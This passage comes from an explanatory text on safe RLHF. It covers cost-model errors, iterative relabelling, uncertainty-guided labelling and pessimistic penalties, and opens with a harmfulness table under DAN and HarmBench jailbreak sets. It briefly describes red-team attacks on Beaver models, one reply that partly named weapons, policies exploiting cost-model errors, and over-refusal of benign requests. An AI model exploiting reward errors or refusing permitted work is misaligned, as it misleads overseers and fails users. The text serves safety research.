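| Qwen3-8B, FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

Better labels clearly led to safer policies, but the paper does not report how often those policies refused benign requests, so part of the gain could come from refusing more. The label noise was also artificial. The "clean" labels are the dataset's original ones, so they still miss any harm that the original annotators overlooked.

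### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

Even accurate labels can become outdated, because training changes which responses the policy gives. Safe RLHF therefore collected new labels on the latest model's responses in every round. From the second round on, these included responses to the researchers' own attacks.

The attacks elicited the kind of response that an inaccurate cost model would reward. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 refused to answer, suggested a concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun, and then refused again. Dai and colleagues call this partial harmfulness and describe it as a by-product of improving helpfulness and harmlessness together. Beaver-v3 refused the same request without naming a weapon. Other attacks used role-play, requests for the advantages of something harmful, or harmful instructions hidden among formatting demands.

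Training favours responses whose harm the cost model underestimates, so labelling the trained policy's responses reveals many more of these damaging errors than labelling the reference policy's responses.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much repeated relabelling reduces overoptimisation. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, much smaller reward models, and a seven-billion-parameter gold model in place of human annotators. Each of four rounds added preferences on 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but gains slowed after the third, and a small amount remained after the fourth with every method they used.

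Keeping the labels from all earlier rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was also the safest choice, because policies continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Safe RLHF instead used each round's trained model as the reference policy for the next, so the KL penalty could preserve bad behavior learned in earlier rounds.

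### Letting uncertainty choose the labels

Developers can also use an ensemble to help decide which responses people should label. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates, distinguishes this use from steering a policy away from uncertain rewards. In the running example, the five cost models disagree most about the disguised answer. A pessimistic developer would raise its cost, while a developer with a labelling budget would show it to an annotator. Labelling also helps with benign requests, because a label can show that an uncertain answer is safe.

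The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). Its method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 prompts. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of reward heads guides the choice of two to compare. With a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. A larger reward model supplied the labels, and the experiment measured general quality. Uncertainty explains only part of the gain, since frequent updates and a small change to the training signal also helped.

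Other methods use different rules to choose which responses to compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on each reward from the spread of an ensemble and uses them to select responses. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours pairs with nearly equal rewards, because those comparisons are the most ambiguous. Applied to the estimated costs in the running example, that rule would first select the refusal and the disguised answer, which are only 2 points apart. Comparing them would expose the error.

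Uncertainty about costs matters most for the responses that a constrained policy is likely to give. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) shows that, in reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, labels should ideally reduce uncertainty about the situations that the best policy would visit. Its method therefore looks for uncertain cases that can lead to high-value ones. A cost model's developer could likewise prioritize labeling responses with uncertain costs and high rewards, and ignore incoherent answers that the policy will never give.

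*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) corrects the reward model without human labels. It searches for responses that one reward model scores highly but on which two models disagree, then adds about 1,000 of them to the training data as the worse response in a pair. After two rounds, the search stopped finding successful attacks. The method assumes that these responses are bad, which is reasonable for the strange text such a search tends to produce. Applied to harm, the same assumption would label uncertain answers as harmful without checking them. Many of those answers would be benign, and the new cost model would learn to rate them as harmful.

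Labeling only the responses on which cost models disagree won't reveal an error that every model shares. A developer should therefore also label some of the policy's responses at random. If 1% of responses contain a harm that the models underestimate, 300 random labels have a 95% chance of including at least one example, whether or not the models disagree about it.

### Combining labels with pessimism

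Collecting more labels is the better remedy when the harm is common enough to sample, annotators can recognize it, and the developer can afford another round of labeling. False alarms on ordinary requests meet all three conditions. A fixed safety margin would make these false alarms worse, while CS-RLHF's results suggest that a few thousand labels might remove most of them.

The cost model is harder to correct for rare harms. If a severe failure occurs once in 10,000 responses, a developer must label about 30,000 randomly sampled responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some harms can also be judged only by experts, who are scarce. In such cases, the cost model will stay uncertain for a long time, and a pessimistic cost may be the only practical protection.

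Pessimism is also useful between rounds of labeling. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round against fixed reward scores, which gave the policy plenty of time to find errors before the next labels arrived. Asghari and colleagues shorten that interval to 64 prompts, but their method needs an annotator who can keep up with training.

Pessimism can interfere with correcting the cost model, because a pessimistic policy mostly stops giving the responses that most need labels. In the running example, about 73 of every 100 responses from the policy trained without pessimism would be disguised answers, compared with about two after training with the ensemble penalty. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) builds on the opposite principle, optimism, which treats uncertain options as better than their current estimates so that the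 policy tries them. A developer could use an optimistic policy only to generate responses for annotators, and release a pessimistic one.

An ensemble penalty works well with this arrangement because it shrinks as new labels reduce the disagreement between cost models, whereas a fixed margin stays the same size until the developer changes it. When the five cost models' scores for the benign answer had a standard deviation of 1.5, the policy refused that request 92% of the time. If new labels cut the standard deviation to 0.25, refusals fall to 50%, and if they also correct the mean to −3, refusals fall to about 8%.

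None of this removes an error that every labeler makes. If annotators consistently accept a technically worded synthesis route, new labels will confirm the low cost, and CleanRM's clean labels will contain the same mistake. The CS-RLHF team settled disagreements by discussion, which makes labels more consistent but doesn't remove an error the annotators all share, and can spread one person's mistake to the rest. The developer needs a judgement from someone who can recognize the harm, such as a chemist who can tell what the route makes.
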